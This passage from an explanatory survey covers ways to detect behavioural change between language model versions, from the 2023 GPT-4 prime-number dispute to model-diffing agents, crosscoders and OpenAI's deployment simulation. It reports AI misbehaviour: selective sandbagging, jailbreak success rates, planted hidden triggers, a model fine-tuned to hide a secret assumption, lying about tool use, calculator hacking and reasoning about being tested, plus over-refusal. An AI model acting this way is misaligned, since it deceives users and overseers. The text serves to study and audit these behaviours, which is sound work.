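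A model can also look abnormal because it is better than the others. Suppose most models refuse requests that contain alarming words and answer dangerous requests that are politely phrased. A model that judged requests by their likely consequences would sometimes answer the first kind and refuse the second. Person-fit could flag it for the same kind of pattern that reveals a selective sandbagger.

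The norm can also become outdated. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that estimates in item response theory depend on the group of test-takers and can't predict results on questions outside the original set. A tester who writes a new prompt must therefore run it on many models before the audit can use it. The study's group also leaves out the most capable systems of its time. Its Anthropic models stop at version 4.5, and it includes only the small "mini" and "nano" sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 generation. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns that future models will need their own calibration. Without it, the audit might flag a normally behaving newer model more or less often than 10% of the time.

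## GPT-4 in March and June 2023, and the tests for behavioural change since

Item response theory needs answers from a large group of models, but comparing a model with its own older version requires only those two. The older version is often still available because developers keep dated copies called snapshots. In July 2023, a comparison of this kind led many readers to believe that in three months GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had lost the ability to recognise prime numbers.

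Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. They also gave the snapshots 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site, and submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge, which accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June.

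Users had already been complaining that ChatGPT was getting worse. Digital Trends reproduced a post that called the June version "objectively worse", and the German broadcaster DW presented the study as support for the complaints.

### Five hundred questions with the same answer

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% without doing any arithmetic, and one that always answered "no" would score zero.

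They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't use a shortcut such as looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that these numbers were prime, and the June version almost always answered that they were composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. All four snapshots usually answered without testing for divisors. One March reply listed every prime it needed to try, up to 139, and then gave an answer without trying any.

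On an even mix of primes and these harder composites, both versions of GPT-4 would therefore have scored about 50%, even though the share of "prime" answers would have fallen from nearly all in March to nearly none in June.

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper, adding composite numbers to the prime test and a second arithmetic task. They also marked the code again after removing any text that wasn't code. GPT-4's results were:

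| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites (revised) | 84% | 51% |
| Code accepted as written (both versions) | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removing extra text (revised) | 52% | 70% |
| Counting happy numbers, told to reason step by step (revised) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, without that instruction (revised) | 27.0% | 32.0% |

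Accuracy on the mixed test still fell by 33 points, apparently because many of the added composites were easy. For example, the March version correctly rejected 16450 because it ends in 0. About two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. If the sample was typical of that range, a model that rejected those numbers and called all the rest prime would score about 84% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, which is what the March version scored. The March version may therefore have used a simple shortcut. The June version did not need one because it called nearly every number composite. Neither score is good evidence that a model could test whether a number is prime.

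### Working code that counted as broken

Less of the code was accepted because the June version put formatting marks, which chat windows use to display code, before and after its programs. LeetCode's judge treated the marks as part of the program and rejected it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct, and so had penalised the model for formatting intended to make its answers more helpful.

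With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. Chen and colleagues still considered the change a problem, because the prompt had asked for code only and the June version had not followed that instruction. A product that passed the replies straight to another program would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such changes can harm users as much as a real loss of ability. Both sides were describing the same replies but disagreed about which property the test should measure.

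### Lost capability and changed behaviour

A model's *capability* is what it can do with a suitable prompt, and its *behaviour* is what it does with the prompt it gets. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a chatbot acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour with fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Capabilities should therefore stay largely the same between updates, while behaviour can vary a lot.

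The second arithmetic task comes closest to separating the two. A number is "happy" if adding the squares of its digits, and repeating this with each result, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers a short interval contained.

When GPT-4 was told to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The June version had mostly stopped following that instruction, and its average reply shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. It usually answered 0 or 1, and always answering 1 would have been right about a third of the time. Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March one, so most of the fall came from no longer writing out the steps. To find out whether the model had also lost the ability to solve the problems, a tester would need a prompt that made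 the June version write out the steps. If it then solved the problems, it still had the ability, but a failure might only mean that the tester hadn't found the right prompt.

The distinction also affects how to read the study's safety results. Chen and colleagues asked 100 questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. When they put the same questions inside a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. The June version was more reluctant, but it could still produce many of the answers it normally withheld.

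These questions have the same weakness as the 500 primes. The right response is always to decline, so a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe. GPT-4's response rate also fell on an opinion survey of 1,506 questions, from 97.6% to 22.1%. A balanced safety test would also include harmless questions, as XSTest does.

The researchers did not endorse the strongest interpretations of their results. Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the study did not suggest OpenAI had deliberately made the model worse. Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

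### A test that bets on a difference

Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently on two runs. In the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so randomness alone couldn't explain the change. But the study had no general rule for deciding when a difference was large enough to matter.

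Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, provide such a rule. Their test imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, prompt after prompt, that the two versions behave differently:

1. The tester sends the same prompt to the old version and the new one.
2. A scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
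3. A small neural network φ, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, converts both ratings into numbers. Its training encourages it to give higher numbers to the kinds of ratings the old version tends to get.
4. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by (1 + φ(old rating) − φ(new rating)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance, the amount of change the tester is willing to accept.
5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the test reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new ratings too, and the tester sends another prompt.

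The tester chooses α, the acceptable risk of a false alarm. With α = 5%, the test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. If the versions differ by no more than the tolerance, no betting strategy makes a profit on average and, by Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the tester looks at the results. With an ordinary significance test, checking after every prompt and stopping at the first positive result would produce far more false alarms.

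Suppose the network's bets increase the wealth by a steady 1% per prompt when the tolerance ε is zero. The wealth then reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038, it takes about 490. With a tolerance of 0.01 or more, the wealth doesn't grow and the test tends not to report a change. Richter and colleagues also prove that the test eventually detects any change larger than the tolerance, provided the network learns well enough.

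The researchers tried the test on three small open models from which they had removed the safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. With ε at zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3. More heavily altered versions needed fewer prompts. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

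Choosing a tolerance is harder, because its units have no everyday meaning. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring differences they considered harmless. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different randomness settings, 0.0038. For translation, they used the distance between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and Llama 3 with a few worked examples in the prompt, about 0.0072.

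They then compared Llama 3 with Aya, a model built for many languages, which they had chosen because it was the better translator. Aya's average score was 0.30, compared with Llama 3's 0.17. The test detected a change in nearly every run after only 100 prompts, as intended. But a developer who saw only that result would not know whether the new model was better or worse.

The result also depends on what the scoring program measures. The test compares the overall distribution of ratings, so it can miss changes that cancel out. With the even mix of primes and hard composites, it would probably find no change in GPT-4 if the program rated each answer as right or wrong, but it would find a very large change if the program rated each answer as "prime" or "composite".

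Richter and colleagues add that their test isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Nobody has a reliable program for scoring some of the behaviour that most concerns safety testers, including deception and sandbagging.

### Checking a hosted model without a score

Many companies sell access to the same openly published models. A company can save money by compressing a model, and its customers may never find out. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's replies with replies from the published model, which the tester runs independently. Unlike the response fingerprints of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, this method compares the text itself, without pass-or-fail verdicts.

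The test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. It then calculates:

distance = average match within the published model's replies + average match within the service's replies − 2 × average match between the two groups

Suppose two replies from the published model match at 30% of positions on average, two replies from the service match at 34%, and a reply from one matches a reply from the other at 28%. The distance is 30 + 34 − 2 × 28 = 8 points. If both groups came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether the 8 points could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least 8 points.

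The median detection rate for compressed and watermarked models was 77.4%, with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered versions of Meta's Llama. They flagged 11 of the services, and each test cost less than $1. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 did.

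A large distance between two services did not reliably mean a large difference in quality. On automatically marked programming problems, distance accounted for only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services. Two services could be far apart even when both failed nearly every problem, if one wrote faulty code and the other wrote gibberish.

Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive, but they reveal even less about behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour for a year would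 cost about $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The researchers monitored 189 services over four months and found 37 probable changes. They did not try to identify the causes, and a change in the response to "x" can't show whether a model has become more willing to help with a crime.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to the tools an AI agent chooses, which brings the testing back towards conduct that users would notice. It can establish that an agent's choices have changed, but someone still has to decide whether the new choices are acceptable.

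### The same model with different rounding

Companies often store the billions of numbers in a language model in shorter formats to save memory, so two copies of a model can be identical except for how their numbers are rounded. Developers may therefore test a model's safety in one format and release it in another.

*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrecisionDiff, a tool that treats the two formats as separate programs and applies differential testing. It looks for harmful prompts that the copy in the reference format refuses but the other copy complies with. When both copies used the same format, their outputs were identical, so any disagreement between the formats came from the rounding.

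For each of 50 harmful requests, an automated search added text to the prompt until the two copies behaved differently or the attempts ran out. On four small open models, the search succeeded for an average of 84% of requests when the formats were BF16 and FP16, two common 16-bit number formats. It succeeded for 99.5% when the formats were 16-bit and 8-bit whole numbers.

These figures are success rates for a deliberate search, and ordinary users would meet such disagreements far less often. In a shorter comparison of BF16 with FP16, randomly chosen additions to requests produced a disagreement for 2% of requests on one model and none on another, while PrecisionDiff found one for 72% and 68%. A tester who relied on random prompts could easily conclude that the two formats were interchangeable.

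The search counted only cases where BF16 refused and FP16 complied, so its 84% success rate also doesn't mean that FP16 is less safe than BF16. Wang and colleagues also ran a shorter search in both directions, and each format failed on prompts that the other handled safely. On average, the search found a request that only FP16 answered in 74% of cases, and in 65% it found one that only BF16 answered.

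Both copies have the same training, so false agreement between them is probably common. The program that judged the replies could also miss failures, since it checked only the first sentence and so counted a refusal followed by harmful content as safe. PrecisionDiff is therefore better at showing how fragile a model's refusals are than at measuring how often the model is unsafe.

### Whether the change is for the worse

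*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in a measured behaviour, in either direction, that exceeds a chosen threshold. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends urgent help in 90% of emergencies before an update and 20% after it. This is clearly worse only because every prompt describes an emergency. A chatbot that recommended urgent help to everyone would score 100%, so a tester would also need prompts about minor problems such as colds and sprained ankles.

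When testers can mark each answer as right or wrong, they can test for a decline directly. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) count only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If neither version is better overall, about half of these changes should be losses and half gains. Suppose the result changes on 100 questions out of 1,000, with 60 losses and 40 gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, there would be at least 60 losses only 2.8% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of a decline. Comparing the two overall scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would miss it, because a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance. In their experiments, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3 percentage points.

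But this test depends on the choice of questions as much as the others do. On the 500 primes, GPT-4 gave 476 fewer correct answers in June than in March, so the test would almost certainly have found a decline. If the researchers had added 500 of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, the gains on the composites would have roughly cancelled out the losses on the primes, and the test would probably have found no decline.

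## Successive Gemini versions compared by an auditing agent

Everyone who tested GPT-4 for changes first had to choose what to measure, such as arithmetic, refusals or toxicity. *Model diffing* is a search for systematic differences between two models without deciding in advance what kind of difference to look for. The name comes from the "diff" that shows programmers which lines of a program have changed, so they don't have to reread all of it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that the method might have caught, before release, the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering.

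Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an informal research update from 2026, describes a language model agent that looks for behavioural differences between two models. Earlier methods mostly compared the models' replies to a fixed list of prompts, which could miss rare differences. DeepMind's agent writes its own prompts, so it can follow up on anything odd it notices.

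### How the agent works

Each investigation goes as follows:

1. The researchers give the agent access to two models, A and B, and one of 50 short starting prompts, such as a request for a haiku or for instructions on hotwiring a car.
2. The agent sends this prompt and then its own prompts to both models, and can ask each model for up to five replies at a time. It sees only the replies, not the models' hidden reasoning.
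3. If a pattern emerges, the agent writes a hypothesis that specifies both what differs and when. It then tries different prompts to find cases where the hypothesis fails.
4. After ten turns at most, the agent writes a report. It must either describe a difference that survived these tests, with counts, or report that it found none.

The agent's instructions tell it to assume that the models are identical until it has evidence of a difference at the 5% significance level. They also warn it about random variation, confirmation bias and small samples.

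These warnings are necessary because an agent can find many traits to compare in ten replies. Suppose it compares two identical models on 20 unrelated traits, such as length, tone and the use of lists. If each trait has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Retesting any trait that passes on new prompts removes most of these flukes, but the same agent both proposes the hypothesis and decides whether it has passed. DeepMind expects that giving the two jobs to separate agents would substantially reduce false findings.

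### Differences between Gemini versions

Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times on pairs of its Gemini models, which produced nearly 50 findings. The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the three most interesting findings for each pair. They report that spot checks confirmed the differences.

Two of the nine published findings directly concern safety. When someone asked for help with severe violence or weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused and often added a suicide or crisis helpline number, even if the request had not mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro refused briefly and offered a helpline only when the user mentioned self-harm.

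The agent also found a safety difference between two smaller models. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused every unsafe request the agent tried, using a stock phrase about being a harmless AI assistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied, and when it refused, it explained why and suggested safe or legal alternatives.

The other seven findings were:

| Models | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
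| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Calculates Fibonacci numbers with matrices | Uses a different fast method |
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Shows enthusiasm with capitals and exclamation marks | Often adds emojis, even in a speech or diary entry |
| 2.0 and 2.5 Flash-Lite | Ends every reply with an extra line break, even when told not to | Does not |
| 2.0 and 2.5 Flash-Lite | Often lists "key improvements" after writing a program from scratch | Uses an ordinary heading |
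| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Often misses an exact word or character count | Hits it every time |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Gives the heroes of short stories varied names | Writes only male heroes, many of them called Elias Thorne |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Misses an indentation error in a Python program | Spots it |

Most of these differences are stylistic, though a habit of writing only male heroes could matter to someone studying bias. The nine published examples can't show how common safety-relevant differences are, because a language model picked them for being interesting.

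### Identical models and planted changes

Google DeepMind ran the agent on pairs of identical models to measure how often it reports differences that don't exist. The rate of false findings was generally low, but not zero.

The researchers then deliberately introduced differences between two otherwise identical models. They combined three behaviours (replying in French, never using the letter "e", and writing in British English) with seven triggers, such as a prompt that mentions an animal. Whenever another language model judged that a prompt met the trigger, they secretly added an instruction to produce the behaviour. The agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for the trigger, with partial credit for an answer that was too narrow.

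The agent often solved the puzzle fully or in part. In one case the altered model replied in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words, and the agent earned full marks for reporting the limit as about 175 characters. The hardest trigger was a spelling mistake, because none of the 50 starting prompts contained one and the agent had to make the mistake itself. In one run with this trigger, the agent reported only that the models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently, and it scored zero.

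The agent was generally better at identifying what had changed than what triggered the changed behaviour. DeepMind cautions that this may reflect the particular triggers and behaviours it chose. But if the pattern holds more widely, a developer may learn that a model sometimes misbehaves without learning which users are at risk.

A second model is most useful when the change is subtle. An auditor that sees only one model can often tell that something is wrong if the model suddenly replies in French, so the researchers tested agents with one model and with two on subtler changes. They made replies about 10% longer, reversed the model's usual way of writing formulas, or changed the indentation of its Python code. The agent with two models almost always did better.

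In one test, the altered model changed its indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with two models noticed the indentation but missed the connection with animals. The agent with one model had no reason to find the indentation odd, because two spaces and four are both normal in Python. It reported instead that the model named all the cats and dogs in its stories Barnaby.

### The model that assumed its user was female

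The agent failed on a harder test, in which the planted behaviour came from training. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had fine-tuned Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B to assume that its user was a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. They trained it on 500 questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a woman, mixed with ten times as many unrelated chat examples. The model learned the secret, answering two-choice questions that depended on gender about as well as the original model did when told the gender.

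Google DeepMind gave the agent the original model and one altered to assume the user was female. The agent missed this assumption but found several other differences, and those the researchers checked seemed to be real. The altered model wrote single short paragraphs where the original used headings and bullet points. It answered logic puzzles without showing its work. In risky situations, such as medical questions, it offered support without first explaining that it was an AI and could not give medical advice.

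DeepMind blames the test model rather than the agent, because the fine-tuning had made the model worse in several conspicuous ways and the agent reported those. A commenter on DeepMind's post pointed out that the training answers were short and plain. The commenter suggested fine-tuning the model on replies it had written itself while instructed that the user was female, which would keep its style closer to the original. DeepMind also proposes using diffing agents while building test models to keep such side effects small.

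This defence is fair for the experiment, but real updates also have conspicuous side effects. The newer Gemini models differ from the older ones in their use of emojis, headings and story characters, and each run of the agent ends once it has validated one difference. A run could therefore end on one of these before the agent finds a rare and harmful change. Telling the agent which differences it has already found, and asking for others, might help.

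Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had also looked for the gender assumption, using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Neither of their two methods found it, so they investigated why. Only 57 of the prompts were likely to reveal a belief about the user's gender. They collected 200 replies to each of these from both models, and fewer than 7% of the replies assumed the user was a woman. At that rate, a model answering all 1,000 prompts once would make the assumption about four times at most, and the original model made it at least as often as the other. A larger search, which found 513 suitable prompts among nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

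The judges were also unreliable. Two replies about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one of them assumed a female user.

The behaviour was still easy to see with the right prompt. When Kempf and colleagues asked what to wear to a wedding, the altered model answered as if the user were a woman. DeepMind's agent therefore missed the behaviour because its questions didn't cover the right topics, and although it was free to ask about weddings, it had no reason to.

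Auditing is much easier when the auditor knows what to look for. Cywiński and colleagues extracted a model's secret more than 90% of the time by starting its reply with words such as "My secret is". But they had told their auditor that the secret was the user's gender, which left only two possible answers.

### Fixed prompts and blind tests

Kempf and colleagues published the first direct comparison of two ways to find differences between models using only their replies. In one, a language model reads each pair of replies and lists the differences. Software then groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis.

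The other method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that converts a language model's internal activity into a list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often tell what each one represents, such as legal language or a polite tone. A separate language model processes the replies of both systems, and the method identifies features that are active more often on one system's replies than on the other's.

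Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge that did not know what the hypothesis predicted decided which of two replies fitted it better, or that neither did. The *frequency* of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which it applied to either reply. Its *accuracy* is the share of those on which the judge chose the predicted model. Earlier work had used a score that amounts to

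frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This score can bury a dangerous change. Kempf and colleagues studied a version of the open model Qwen that had been through fine-tuning on risky financial advice and had begun to give harmful advice more generally. Three of the hypotheses about it were:

| What the altered model does | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
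| Invents facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |

The harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, so it would rank far below the change in length in a list sorted by the combined score. Kempf and colleagues recommend reporting the two numbers separately, which lets a safety tester look for differences that are rare but consistent.

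The two methods were about equally accurate, but the language model described differences in more useful terms. For example, a direct count found tables in 13.9% of replies from a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 0.7% from the stable version. The language model reported more tables, while the sparse autoencoder reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that mark out a table.

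Differences between these two Gemini versions were harder to identify than those in the fine-tuned test models. The language model's hypotheses averaged 63% accuracy and the sparse autoencoder's averaged 72%, where guessing would give 50%. On the test models, both averages were above 87%.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) guard against chance findings more strictly than DeepMind's agent does. They sort prompts by subject, and for each subject a language model proposes one hypothesis from about 20 pairs of replies. Another language model then scores replies to new prompts without being told which system wrote them. A statistical correction for the number of hypotheses limits the expected share of false hypotheses among those that pass to 5%.

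In each run of their main test, Pope and colleagues secretly gave one copy of a Gemini model one of 36 personalities. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that correctly described the personality, even though the prompts were about other subjects. But these personalities affected the model's replies on almost every subject, so the test is good evidence that the method finds broad changes and little evidence about whether it finds rare ones like the gender assumption.

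### Crosscoders and internal differences

Testers with full access to two models can compare their internal activity as well as their replies. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They continued training a sparse autoencoder on the fine-tuned version to see how the autoencoder's features changed.

Two unrelated models are harder to compare, because the same position in their internal activity need not mean the same thing. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for both models. For each feature, it learns a separate direction in each model's internal activity. The length of the direction shows how much the feature contributes to reproducing that model's activity, so a simple measure of whether a feature belongs to model A is

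length in A / (length in A + length in B)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and 1 means only A uses it. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features because they help reproduce both models. In a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89.

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some features for each model by fixing their length at zero in the other model. On artificial data where they knew the right answer, this found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it usually also produced more false positives.

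In Qwen, the crosscoder found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce propaganda, and suppressing it made the answer more truthful. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features like these. But when they compared OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a Chinese one, they also found an unexpected feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text it was supposed to quote.

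Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs with different random starting points. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to list possible differences, which testers then check by other means.

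Crosscoders may also be least reliable for successive versions of one model. In preliminary tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating features when they compared a model with its fine-tuned version. Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that fine-tuning can change how a model represents an existing feature, and current methods can't distinguish this from a new feature.

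*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs less access. Its method gives two models the same ordinary text, compares the scores each assigns to every possible next word or word fragment, and counts which ones the newer model favours more. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes gives "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text, where it would almost never write the word. In models with planted biases, the method found more than a third of the biases without looking for any in particular. It might therefore detect some tendencies that rarely appear in replies, but it requires both models to split text into the same fragments.

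More access to a model does not always lead to better audit results. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing agents by giving them various tools and counting how often they identify the hidden behaviours in a set of models. The best tools that only sent prompts and read replies beat those that examined the models' internal activity.

### Which version is right

Some of the Gemini findings are easy to judge. A user who asks for exactly 37 words has specified the correct length, and the Python program did contain an error.

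DeepMind calls Gemini 2.5 Pro's tendency to offer helplines "over-triggering", but comparing Gemini versions can't establish that the tendency is excessive. A person asking how to make a weapon may be curious, angry or suicidal, so someone has to judge whether an unexpected helpline number helps a few users enough to justify irritating others.

Likewise, a developer can't tell from the Flash-Lite finding whether the newer model is less safe. The change was an improvement if the newer model complied with harmless requests that its predecessor had refused unnecessarily, but a serious fault if the requests were dangerous. To find out, people must read the requests and replies, or run a separate test with both harmful and harmless prompts. Developers can separately try to forecast from earlier deployments how often real users would get such replies.

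The comparison also misses faults that both versions share. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both helped with the same dangerous request in the same way, the agent would correctly report no difference. In a harmless example, the auditor that saw one model reported the pets called Barnaby, but the researchers had changed only the layout of that model's Python code, so the unaltered model almost certainly used the name just as often.

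## Forecasting GPT-5.4's misbehaviour from its predecessors

Knowing that two versions of a model differ doesn't tell a developer how often users will run into the difference. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for estimating this before it releases a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

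1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, along with everything that came earlier in each conversation.
2. Remove the current model's reply and let the unreleased model write its own.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grading model check every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it marks is the forecast.
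5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

The main test concerned GPT-5.4, whose predecessor was GPT-5.2. The test messages were realistic because they came from users' conversations with GPT-5.2. A competing forecast assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as it had been in GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Thinking, a still older model, graded the replies.

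Nobody compared GPT-5.4's replies with GPT-5.2's, so the simulation can also count faults the two models share, if the grader detects them.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

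Williams and colleagues filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which were blind but made after release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### The forecast of no change

Forecasting no change takes no effort, but the simulation did not clearly beat that forecast. It was closer to the observed rate in 11 of the 20 categories, about what chance would give, and had no overall advantage on the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance (p = 0.66).

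That score measures how surprising the outcome is under each forecast. For K cases in N replies and a forecast rate p, it is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

and lower is better. Common kinds of misbehaviour affect it most. The simulation gained most on lying about tools, but it lost slightly more on fabricated facts. There it forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies, while GPT-5.2's rate was 268 and GPT-5.4's turned out to be 322. For the p-value, the researchers swapped the two forecasts' scores in every possible combination of categories. In 66% of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it had in reality.

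The simulation did better in the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the more accurate forecast in 8 of them. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies. Because these figures are rounded, those for reinforcing delusions imply a factor slightly below 1.5.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate (forecast of no change) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's rate | Closer forecast |
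|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | Simulation |
| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | Simulation |
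| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | No change |

The simulation gave the better forecast in only three of the other nine categories. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will see their rates change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

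The three losses are also the most worrying kind of error, because they would have falsely reassured a developer deciding whether to release the model. In each, the simulation forecast that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's level, but it rose.

Two other measures make the simulation look more accurate, but for GPT-5.4 a forecast of no change scores about as well on both. The first is correlation. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for no change. The second measure is the typical error. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating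 deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the no-change forecast was also typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their inputs, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Before the corrections, the simulation had won 12 of the 20 categories, with a p-value of 0.20.

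### Predicting the direction of change

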